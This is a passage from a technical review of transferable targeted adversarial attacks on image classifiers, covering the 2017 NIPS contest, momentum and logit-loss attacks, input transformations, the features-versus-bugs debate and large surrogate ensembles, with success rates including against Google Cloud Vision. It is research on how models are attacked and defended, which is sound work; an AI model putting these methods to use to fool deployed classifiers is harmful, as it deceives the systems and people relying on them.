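Later measurements suggest that training affects how well gradients align. *RobustBlack* (2024) used 1,000 ImageNet images to compare the gradients of ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The robust networks' gradients aligned better with each other than with those of ordinary networks, even when the robust networks differed greatly in design and size.

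Findings conflict on which kind of network makes the better surrogate. *RobustBlack* found that robust surrogates made attacks on ordinary networks less effective. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) recommends robust surrogates when the victim is unknown, because perturbations made with them worked across many designs. It also found that ordinary networks with closely related designs shared weaknesses.

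Two papers from October 2026 give reasons not to treat gradient cosine as a measure of transfer. *FlyHack* tested 50 networks modelled on the wiring of a fly's visual system, along with six convolutional networks. Convolutional networks of the same size had an average gradient cosine of −0.08, yet half of the fixed-size perturbations transferred between them, though that rate is weak evidence because it comes from only 24 outcomes. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* compared two attacks on radar signal classifiers. The older attack followed the victims' gradients more closely for most of the optimisation, but the paper's own attack transferred better.

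*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) trained a surrogate further so that its internal features became more like those of a second ImageNet network. In its examples, images made on the retrained surrogate fooled the second network, while those made on the original didn't.

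## Later retests: how much of the difficulty lay in the attack

When Liu and colleagues made targeted adversarial examples using a single surrogate network, other networks almost never gave them the target label. Either separately trained networks share few weaknesses that such examples can exploit, or the attack was bad at finding them. Researchers have since repeated the test with better attacks, and other networks give the target label much more often.

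### The NIPS 2017 competition

In 2017, Google Brain organised a contest between attacks and defences for ImageNet classifiers, with separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* describes the rules. In the targeted track, each team submitted a program that received images and target labels and had to fool the defence track's classifiers without querying them. The organisers ran 65 targeted attacks on 5,000 secret images, in batches of 100. For each batch they drew an L-infinity limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 at random and allowed 500 seconds. An attack earned a point each time a defence gave the target label, so its score is a matching rate averaged over all defences and images.

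The best targeted attack scored 0.40, while the best untargeted attack scored 0.78. The organisers' own 20-step targeted attack scored 0.20. Every targeted attack failed completely against at least one defence.

Much of the 0.40 score probably didn't come from transfer. The winners, a Tsinghua University team that included Yinpeng Dong, saw no targeted transfer in their own tests, so they attacked several widely used public networks directly. This works if a defender has built on one of those networks. The second-placed defence, for instance, was one of them with random resizing and padding added in front.

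The third-placed team measured transfer more directly. They attacked ten networks one at a time, with ten iterations each, and tested the images on other networks. The images lowered those networks' accuracy but almost never produced the target label. The team also found that averaging the surrogates' losses worked better than Liu and colleagues' method of averaging their probabilities.

### Averaging past gradients

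Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks with a method that adds momentum to the iterative attack. In the untargeted version, each iteration makes two updates:

g_new = μ · g_old + gradient / ‖gradient‖₁

x_new = x_old + α · sign(g_new)

The running total g starts at zero, α is the step size, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The constant μ sets how much of the previous total to keep. With μ = 1, which the team used in its untargeted entry, every earlier gradient counts as much as the newest. Dividing by the norm keeps an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. A targeted attack uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step.

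The gradient at any one image partly reflects quirks of the surrogate near that image. If a pixel's gradient keeps changing sign, its values cancel in the running total, while gradients that keep the same sign add up. Dong and colleagues argue that this makes the updates steadier and moves the image past poor local optima, where a plain iterative attack overfits to the surrogate.

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, momentum raised the rate of untargeted transfer from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%. Some of this gain may come from larger changes to the image, because more pixels reach the limit when the signs of their updates vary less between steps. This fits the higher RMSD that Chen and colleagues measured with momentum.

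### More iterations and another loss

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that earlier tests had stopped targeted attacks too soon. Researchers typically ran them for 20 iterations or fewer, as they did untargeted attacks, but targeted attacks converge much more slowly. The contest's time limit had also encouraged short runs. The winning targeted attack ran 20 or 40 iterations on its ensembles and used 392 of the 500 seconds allowed for a typical batch.

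Zhao and colleagues used the contest's 1,000 development images and their target labels. The L-infinity limit was 16 and the step size 2, so a pixel could reach the limit in eight steps. Further iterations can still revise which values go up and which go down within that limit. All the attacks used momentum, random resizing of the image and smoothing of the gradient. The table shows matching rates for cross-entropy and for the "logit loss", −Z_t, which is the target label's logit with its sign reversed.

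| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy, 20 iterations | Cross-entropy, 300 | Logit loss, 20 | Logit loss, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1% | 19.4% | 17.2% | 43.7% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 11.2% |
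| Inception-v3 → ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 2.9% |

The two changes work best together. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the extra 280 iterations added 16 percentage points with cross-entropy and 43 with the logit loss. After only 20 iterations, the choice of loss made little difference for this pair, so short tests would have shown little of the logit loss's benefit.

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, repeated the logit-loss test and averaged five runs. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, they found matching rates of 31.4% after 20 iterations, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, a less similar network, the rates were 3.1%, 8.6% and 10.9%. They built on the original code and used the same images and network designs, so the agreement shows the result is repeatable, but not that it would hold for other images or designs.

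Two of the pairs also appeared in the 2017 experiments. Liu and colleagues had 1 match in 100 from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 with an RMSD of about 23, while Zhao and colleagues reached 62.7% with an RMSD of at most 16. The rate in the opposite direction rose from 2% to 11.2%.

However, too few iterations can't explain the 2017 result. Liu and colleagues ran 100, and their loss had stopped falling by then. Zhao and colleagues reached a targeted transfer rate of 17.3% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 with cross-entropy and only 20 iterations. Random resizing more likely explains the difference. When Zhao and colleagues tested their three added techniques separately, resizing alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or smoothing alone barely improved on the original poor rates.

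The choice of target label also affects transfer. Liu and colleagues had chosen labels far in meaning from the true one. Zhao and colleagues varied the target label's rank in the network's original scores. With the logit loss, the matching rate fell from 83.8% for the second-ranked label to 52.8% for the last of the 1,000. With cross-entropy, it fell from 89.9% to 25.1%. Unlikely labels are therefore harder to transfer, but the drop is about half as large with the logit loss.

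Ensemble attacks also improved. When the surrogates included relatives of the victim, 100 iterations gave an average matching rate of about 88% with either loss. In the comparable 2017 test, the rate for held-out ResNets was 38% to 46%, even though the perturbations were about twice as large.

Liu and colleagues had left open whether a much smaller change could transfer a chosen label if the attacker used several surrogates. Zhao and colleagues attacked four ResNets together, using only ten target labels and an L-infinity limit of 8, which keeps the RMSD to about a quarter of its 2017 value. DenseNet-121 gave the target label for 92.6% of the images and VGG-16 for 87.0%, although neither design was in the ensemble. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the rates were 44.5% and 46.8%.

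The gain was smaller on a commercial service. Zhao and colleagues submitted 100 images to Google Cloud Vision and counted an attack as successful if the target label, or one close in meaning, appeared anywhere in the returned list. The logit loss succeeded on 18% and cross-entropy on 7%. Weng and colleagues later got 16% with the logit loss. In both tests, the true label disappeared from the list for 51% of the logit-loss images.

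### Why the loss matters when steps ignore size

Cross-entropy for the target label t can be written in terms of logits:

−log p_t = −Z_t + log(exp(Z_1) + … + exp(Z_m))

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target logit Z_t is p_t − 1, where p_t is the probability the surrogate gives the target label. When p_t reaches 0.99, the derivative is only −0.01, and it gets closer to zero as p_t rises further. The derivative of the logit loss stays at −1. Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage of the logit loss to this stronger gradient.

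This can't be the whole explanation, because the attacks use only the gradient's sign. A gradient 100 times smaller gives the same step. Momentum doesn't make the gradient's size matter either, since it rescales each gradient before adding it to the running total.

The two losses also give gradients with different directions. Cross-entropy has a derivative of p_i with respect to every other logit Z_i, so its gradient with respect to the image is

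(p_t − 1) · ∇Z_t + the sum of p_i · ∇Z_i over every other label i

where ∇Z_i is the gradient of label i's logit. Suppose that the target label has a probability of 0.99, label A has 0.008 and label B has 0.002. Apart from a factor of 0.01, which the sign step ignores, the attack moves along ∇Z_t − 0.8·∇Z_A − 0.2·∇Z_B. It therefore puts much of its effort into holding down the surrogate's own runners-up, and another network may have different ones. The logit loss moves along ∇Z_t alone.

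Weng and colleagues tracked the logits during attacks on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target label's lead stopped growing early, and then its logit fell along with those of the competing labels. With the logit loss, the target label's logit kept rising.

They also divided the logits by a temperature T inside the cross-entropy loss, as defensive distillation does during training. A higher temperature spreads the effort of holding down rivals over more labels. At a very high temperature, all the rivals count almost equally and their contributions nearly cancel, which leaves roughly the direction of the logit loss. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the matching rates after 300 iterations were:

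| Loss | Matching rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 (the usual loss) | 42.7% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 100 | 72.3% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% |

The sign step removes any overall change in scale, so these differences must come from the gradient's direction. The harm seems to come from concentrating on one or two other labels. Suppressing other labels doesn't seem harmful in itself, because T = 5 still does some of it and beats the logit loss here. But the best temperature depends on the surrogate. From VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, T = 5 reached only 7.8%, compared with 13.9% for the logit loss.

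### Transforming the image at every step

An input transformation alters the image temporarily while the attacker computes the gradient. With random resizing, the attacker resizes the image by a random amount, pads the edges, computes the gradient through these operations and applies the step to the image at its original size. A pattern that works only when its pixels line up exactly with the surrogate's filters tends to fail at the next size, so the attack favours patterns that work at many sizes and positions. Such patterns are more likely to work on another network, much as training on varied images helps a classifier with new ones. Smoothing the gradient approximates averaging it over shifted copies of the image, but it uses the same shifts every time, which may be why it helps less.

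The contest's runner-up had tried random transformations in 2017 but dropped them from the targeted attack because they severely reduced success, even on the surrogates. The attack may have run for too few iterations to find a pattern that survives so many variations.

Stronger transformations have since raised matching rates on Inception-v3. One of them, ODI, renders the image on the surface of a randomly chosen 3D object under varying viewpoints and lighting. Weng and colleagues report that ODI with the logit loss reached a matching rate of 67.4% from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, compared with 10.9% for random resizing. Here too, most of the difficulty seems to have come from the attack, although Zhao and colleagues had suggested that Inception's unusual design might explain its low rates.

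### Current rates

Some newer attacks work on the surrogate's internal features. Clean Feature Mixup randomly blends the features of the altered image with those of ordinary photographs, so the perturbation has to work despite the interference. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* first makes an adversarial image in the usual way and then fine-tunes it using the surrogate's features. The fine-tuning raised the matching rate from 11.3% to 50.3% for cross-entropy attacks from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16. Other researchers instead trained the surrogate to resist small perturbations.

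Networks may attend to different parts of an image, so *Everywhere Attack* (2025) attacks many small regions as well as the whole. This is meant to place evidence for the target label in whichever parts the victim network uses.

Wang and colleagues tested these and other attacks using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, an L-infinity limit of 16, and 300 iterations. The table includes L2T, a transformation method developed for untargeted attacks.

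| Victim | Logit loss | Clean Feature Mixup | Everywhere Attack | L2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 22.8% | 54.2% | 64.2% | 80.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 (convolutional) | 16.7% | 62.9% | 72.7% | 88.6% |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 19.4% | 46.9% | 44.5% | 79.4% |
| ViT (transformer) | 2.4% | 21.6% | 23.0% | 41.5% |
| PiT (transformer) | 5.5% | 38.1% | 46.0% | 75.3% |
| Swin (transformer) | 10.5% | 46.0% | 54.7% | 84.3% |
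| Visformer (transformer) | 24.7% | 63.7% | 72.6% | 93.6% |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

L2T's average success rate is 83% on the three convolutional networks and 74% on the four transformers, while Everywhere Attack's is 60% and 49%. Results vary widely among the transformers. ViT is the hardest undefended victim for all four attacks, and Visformer is the easiest of the transformers. Some other attacks in the benchmark do better on average on the transformers than on the convolutional networks. Targeted examples can therefore transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer, although ViT remains much more resistant.

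L2T also succeeded 86.8% of the time against the denoising defence that won the 2017 contest.

The benchmark's rates don't always agree with those in earlier papers. The logit loss reached 62.7% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 in tests by Zhao and colleagues, but only 22.8% in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues generally test each technique on its own, so they may have left out random resizing. They also recommend newer ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, so the two papers may have used different ResNet-50 weights.

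Retests also change how attacks rank. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports that its method beats ODI by 6% on average. In the benchmark, however, that method averages 10.8% over all models, while ODI averages 21.9%.

Wang and colleagues identify several weaknesses in how researchers compare attacks. Papers often treat different kinds of methods as rivals, although an attacker could combine them. Some papers test images with fractional pixel values that an ordinary image file couldn't store. Others don't account for the computation needed to calculate gradients on many copies of the image at every step, which makes an attack that succeeds by searching longer look like a better idea.

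The benchmark's text calls Everywhere Attack the state of the art among transformation methods, but L2T has higher success rates on every undefended victim. The text also defines success as any misclassification, but the targeted tables must mostly use a stricter count, because the adversarially trained network misclassifies about 40% of images even under weak untargeted attacks, while targeted success rates against it are close to zero. The method OPS has a targeted rate of 45.2% on that network, which looks like a count of all errors.

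### How much of the difficulty remains

The attack caused most of the 2017 failure to transfer target labels between ordinary convolutional networks. Better methods now transfer the chosen label in most cases from a single ResNet-50, with smaller changes to the image than Liu and colleagues used. More computation alone would not have achieved this. When Wang and colleagues ran the 2017 ensemble attack with momentum for 300 iterations, each of the four transformers gave the target label on at most 0.9% of images, whereas L2T did far better with one surrogate.

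Attacks still succeed less often when they must produce a chosen label. MBA, an attack that samples many variants of a surrogate, made Swin misclassify 82.1% of images and ViT 53.7% when any wrong label counted. For a chosen label, its success rates were 52.3% and 14.8%, even with 30 times as many iterations.

The choice of surrogate also affects transfer. In the tests by Weng and colleagues, ODI's matching rate on nine other networks averaged 53.4% when the surrogate was ResNet-50, but only 16.9% when it was Inception-v3. Such gaps may narrow, as the gap for Inception-v3 as a victim did, so current rates are only a lower limit on how often chosen labels can transfer.

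Adversarial training is the clearest remaining barrier. Apart from the suspect OPS figure, no targeted attack in the benchmark exceeded a 0.3% success rate on the adversarially trained network, close to the 0.1% expected by chance. The strongest untargeted method still made that network misclassify 70.8% of the images.

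## Ilyas and colleagues, 2019: what targeted perturbations contain

Better attacks made target labels transfer more often, but that doesn't explain why a perturbation computed on one network should push another towards the same label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that the perturbation contains real evidence for the target label. People can't see this evidence, but networks learn to use it from ordinary photographs, and those trained on similar photographs learn to use much the same evidence.

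### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- **Useful:** the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so the feature tends to have the same sign as the label.
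- **Robust:** the average stays above zero even if an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image.
- **Non-robust:** the feature is useful, but an attacker can push the average below zero.

Suppose the average is 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5. The feature helps on ordinary images, but under attack its average falls to −0.2 and it points to the wrong label.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, even one that an attack could easily change. If these fragile patterns are in the photographs, two networks trained on separate samples will probably both learn them. A perturbation that adds a pattern typical of ostriches should then push both networks towards "ostrich". This would explain why the attacker's chosen label transfers, whereas similar boundaries around the true label explain only why both networks make errors.

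### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether perturbations contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on nothing else that could help it:

1. Train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target label t for every training image.
3. Perturb each image for 100 gradient steps to lower the ResNet-50's loss for t, within a small L2 budget.
4. Discard the true label and store the altered image with the label t.
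5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images alone.
6. Test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

The perturbation budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine labels, such as "dog" and "insect". Both budgets allow an RMSD of about 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, close to that of the ostrich images. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs.

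The researchers chose the target labels in two ways. They drew a label at random for each image, or they shifted every label to the next one on the list, so that images of birds were labeled "cat" and images of cats were labeled "deer".

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images, nine ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
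| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, shifted target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the nine-label ImageNet set. The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret because 118 of the 203 categories in the ImageNet set are dogs. If the test images follow those proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would be right 58% of the time, though training on the shifted labels would not lead it to do so.

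### Why shifted labels are the better test

With random target labels, the shape of a dog appears about equally often with every label, so the new network should learn nothing from it. But a perturbation can also shift a robust feature slightly toward the target class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate this with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can change by 0.1.

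Under random labels, half the cats get the label "cat" and a value of 1.1, and the other half get "dog" and 0.9. Half the dogs get the label "cat" and a value of −0.9, and the other half get "dog" and −1.1. The feature averages 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for images labelled "dog", so a network can learn the correct rule from it. Under shifted labels, every cat gets the label "dog" and a value of 0.9, and every dog gets "cat" and −0.9. A network that relies on this feature will learn the rule backwards, so any success on ordinary images must come from other features.

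Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect with a linear classifier that could use only ten features known to resist small perturbations. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.5% after training on the random-label images and 6.81%, below chance, after training on the shifted ones. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that is the ImageNet figure, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. Robust features may therefore account for a good part of the random-label result, but Goh found no sign that they helped with shifted labels.

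The network trained on shifted CIFAR-10 images gave the shifted label for 16.2% of ordinary test images and the true label for 43.7%, so it had relied more on the invisible patterns than on what the images showed. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, whose answers are seldom affected by such small changes. A new network trained on the resulting images gave the true label for only 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%.

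Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, building training images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses. They made these by altering unrelated photographs until that network's last internal layer responded to them as it did to the original training images. An ordinary network trained on the new images was 48.2% accurate under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for one trained on the originals. Both networks were trained with the same method, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data.

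### Designs that learn the patterns are easier to fool

If shared fragile patterns cause transfer, network designs that are good at learning them should also be easy to fool. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the shifted-label images made with the ResNet-50. They then measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. The designs that learned more from the shifted-label images were also fooled more often. The relationship also appeared when only predictions of the target label counted as successes.

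They show this in plots without a correlation coefficient, and five designs with one surrogate are not much evidence. The design itself could also be the cause, because a network that processes images much like a ResNet-50 might do better on both measures. Engstrom and colleagues allow for this, saying that perhaps only certain designs can learn some of the features.

### The exchange in *Distill*

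In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, with replies. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the new network was learning to copy the old one from its mistakes, and that this doesn't require perturbations. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 63.1%, had it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of real digits.

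Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying features is what they propose. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass a "frog", and a new network trained on that mistake learns a real association between green and frogs. The new network does well on ordinary images only if the features it copied are useful there. Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels isn't surprising in itself. But it is weaker evidence about what a small perturbation contains, because unaltered photographs can pass on robust features such as background colour.

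Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed targeted examples that don't transfer. The attack on a network f minimises

loss of f for t + average loss of ten other networks for the true label y

f must therefore label the image t, while the other ten networks, which have the same design but different starting weights, must still classify it correctly. Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained network not used in the attack. The last two columns of the table give the results of repeating the shifted-label experiment with each kind of perturbation.

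| CIFAR-10 attack | Target label on f | Target label on a fresh network | Trained on the images: gives true label | Trained on the images: gives shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Perturbations can thus make one network output the target label almost every time, yet contain nothing that another network responds to or can learn from. Nakkiran calls such perturbations "bugs" and concludes that whether an adversarial example is a bug or a feature depends on the method used to find it.

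Bugs can also arise when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier for this task can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But after the ResNet-18 had fitted almost all the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 reversed its classification of almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network.

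Engstrom and colleagues accept all this and say they never claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful features. They argue that Nakkiran's examples strengthen their account of transfer, because preventing the examples from transferring also removed what a new network could learn from them. When they add his data set to their plot of learning against transfer, it falls on the trend line.

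That reading is fair, but the way the examples are constructed partly guarantees the result. The attack lowers the ten networks' loss for the true label, so it may add evidence for that label as well as leave out evidence for t. This would push a new network even more strongly toward learning the shifted labels.

Nakkiran's standard attacks also qualify the original result. The L-infinity version produced a network that predicted the shifted label more often than the true one (40.4% to 23.7%), so the invisible patterns don't always influence the network more than the visible ones. Both true-label accuracies are lower than the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, though still well above chance.

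### Patterns tied to what people see

If fragile features are useful, they could be artefacts of the data set, unrelated to anything a person would recognise, or small parts of recognisable things, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many are parts of recognisable things, and describe these features as entangled with robust ones.

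They trained networks on relabelled, perturbed images, as before, and tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. A network that had learned only artefacts should do no better than chance on these. With random target labels, accuracy was 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10 and 24% to 31% on the nine ImageNet labels, depending on the robustness of the network used to rebuild the test images. With shifted labels, it was 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on ImageNet.

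The ImageNet results are clearly above the 11% expected by chance. The shifted-label results on CIFAR-10 barely exceed 10%, though Springer and colleagues point out that robust features should have lowered them below that. Their shifted-label network also reached only 21.9% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, half the original figure, so it had learned less that could appear in these results.

### Slightly robust surrogates

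An object can have many small parts that predict its label equally well, and two networks may rely on different ones. Springer and colleagues reasoned that features that survive at least a small perturbation should be shared by more networks, so adversarial examples made on a surrogate trained to use those features should transfer better.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this on ImageNet. They used ResNet-50 surrogates that others had adversarially trained against L2 changes of different sizes. They ran Zhao and colleagues' logit-loss attack for 300 iterations with an L-infinity limit of 16. The table shows matching rates for 1,000 images with random target labels.

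| Victim | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained against changes of 0.1 | Surrogate trained against changes of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Across all eight convolutional victims, the average success rate rose from 43% to 73% with the slightly robust surrogate and to 57% with the more robust one. The attack was the same each time, so the gain came from what the surrogate had learned. The success rate against CLIP rose from almost nothing to more than a quarter, even though CLIP learned to match images with captions and never trained on ImageNet's labels.

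The decline at higher robustness may help explain why later papers disagree about robust surrogates. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust network doesn't use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks depend on, so an attack computed on it doesn't change those features. Against adversarially trained victims, success kept increasing as the surrogate became more robust, whereas examples from an ordinary surrogate didn't transfer. The near-zero rates for such victims in the 2026 benchmark, which used an ordinary ResNet-50, may therefore be partly due to the surrogate.

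To see whether the victim's internal features changed too, Springer and colleagues altered 990 photographs so that the surrogate's last internal layer responded as it did to one of ten other photographs. They then measured how similar the altered image and the imitated one were in the victim's last internal layer. For VGG-16, the average cosine was 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with one trained against changes of 0.1, and 0.33 again with one trained against changes of 5. For ViT, the figures were 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09. (Cosines for different victims aren't comparable. CLIP had 0.53 even with the ordinary surrogate, from which almost no target labels transferred.)

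They conclude that ordinary networks may share few features, and that transfer between them may depend on a few very vulnerable ones. This can be consistent with the idea that networks learn the same fragile patterns, despite the apparent conflict, because a feature is robust only up to a given size of perturbation. An L2 change of 0.1 to an ImageNet photograph alters pixel values by a root mean square of less than 0.1 on the 0 to 255 scale, while the attack allowed up to 16. A feature can easily survive the smaller change but be reversed by the larger. The two findings are consistent if the most widely shared weaknesses are features of this kind, and the patterns that the smallest changes can reverse differ more between networks.

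### Do people respond to the same patterns?

If perturbations contain parts of recognisable things, they might slightly affect people too. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that people shown perturbed images leaned towards the target label. The effect is much stronger on a network, which may confidently label an elephant a "clock" where a person might notice only a flaw in the picture.

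Earlier experiments had disagreed about how far people and networks respond alike. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, from 2019, reported that people could reliably anticipate a network's label for many kinds of adversarial image, including pictures that looked like television static. A year later, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. It fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for factors such as which images they had selected and which answers they offered. People may have been guessing from colour or other superficial cues. Static and other artificial pictures also differ from photographs with small perturbations, so these results are only indirect evidence about the later finding.

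### Features stored in overlapping directions

Newer explanations of adversarial examples are based on the network's internal representations. A network may represent more features than its layers have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to one another, so changing one feature also changes the values the network computes for others.

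A layer with two dimensions can store three features, A, B and C, in directions 120 degrees apart, so that the cosine between any two is −0.5. If the network measures a feature by how far the layer's output extends in that feature's direction, an image with one unit of A gives a reading of 1 for A. An attacker who adds 0.4 units each of B and C lowers that reading to 0.6 without changing the amount of A. In a larger layer, small changes can add up. If 100 features each have a cosine of 0.1 with A, raising all of them or lowering all of them by only 0.05 changes the reading for A by 0.5.

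*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested this on synthetic tasks with a controlled amount of overlap. Superposition was enough to make the networks vulnerable, and the perturbations found by an ordinary gradient attack lined up with the best ones predicted from the overlaps. Networks trained on similar data developed similar patterns of interference, and the researchers attribute the transfer of attacks to this similarity. In the example, the same change would work on a second network only if B and C also overlapped with A in that network, with the same sign. This adds a possible mechanism that the 2019 account lacked.

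*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that in toy models, superposition and robustness each changed when the researchers changed the other. In a ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because they had no way to control superposition directly. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, but their direct evidence that changing superposition changes robustness comes only from toy models.

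Interference alone also doesn't easily explain the results from the relabelled images. If a perturbation towards "cat" only changed unrelated features that overlapped with "cat" in the first network, a new network would learn to treat those features as signs of a cat, which wouldn't help it recognise ordinary cats. But the network trained on shifted labels classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

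## Larger ensembles and commercial multimodal models, 2024–2026

The 2017 ensemble attack combined four surrogate models. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Chuan Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combined up to 64, then used the same approach to attack commercial models that describe images in words.

### From 4 surrogates to 64

The argument for larger ensembles is an analogy with training. A network learns from a sample of photographs and must then classify new ones. Similarly, an attacker adjusts an image until it fools a set of surrogate networks, then needs it to fool a network outside that set. The surrogates correspond to training data, and the pixel values correspond to the parameters that training adjusts. A perturbation made on one surrogate overfits to it, much as a network overfits when trained on a handful of photographs, so adding surrogates may help for the same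 reason that adding photographs does.

To test this, Chuan Liu and colleagues collected 64 public ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to recent transformers, and formed random ensembles of between 1 and 64. They altered 100 images from the 2017 contest with an L-infinity limit of 8, using five target labels: cat, car, ship, deer and bird. The seven victims were Swin transformers and two newer families of convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. The matching rate rose roughly as

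success rate = α · log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates. C is the rate with one surrogate, since log 1 = 0, and α sets how much each doubling adds. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 therefore adds as much as going from 1 to 2. The average squared error of the fit implies a typical miss of 5 to 6 percentage points. In a comparison with the same settings, three of the victims gave the target label, "car" or "ship", for 58% to 79% of images.

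The formula can hold only within a range, because log T has no upper limit, while a success rate cannot exceed 100%. If one surrogate gave 10% and each doubling added 10 points, the rate would reach 100% with 512 surrogates and an impossible 110% with 1,024, so the curve has to flatten before then. In their untargeted tests, the researchers cut the perturbation limit to 2 because larger changes quickly brought the rate to 100%. They describe the victims' loss as falling exponentially, but they fit it with a straight line against log T, which means that each doubling of the number of surrogates lowers the loss by the same amount.

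They prove a related result for the ideal case in which the surrogates are independent draws from the population of networks the attack is meant to fool. The gap between the attack's average loss and the best possible one then shrinks in proportion to 1/T. They acknowledge that their networks don't meet this condition, since all are public models pretrained on ImageNet. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect improvement, but it doesn't predict the logarithmic relationship.

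The 64 surrogates also include many closely related models, such as eight RegNets, seven VGGs and six EfficientNets. If the quirks of any two surrogates had a correlation of 0.1, averaging over all 64 would reduce the quirks only as much as averaging over about nine independent networks. Adding more surrogates with the same correlation would never raise that number above ten.

The result doesn't depend only on the number of surrogates. With the same limit of 8, the four ResNets that Zhao, Liu and Larson attacked in 2020 gave matching rates of about 90% on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. Those victims were older convolutional networks, probably more like the surrogates than a Swin transformer is, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a few surrogates that resemble the victim can work better than dozens that don't.

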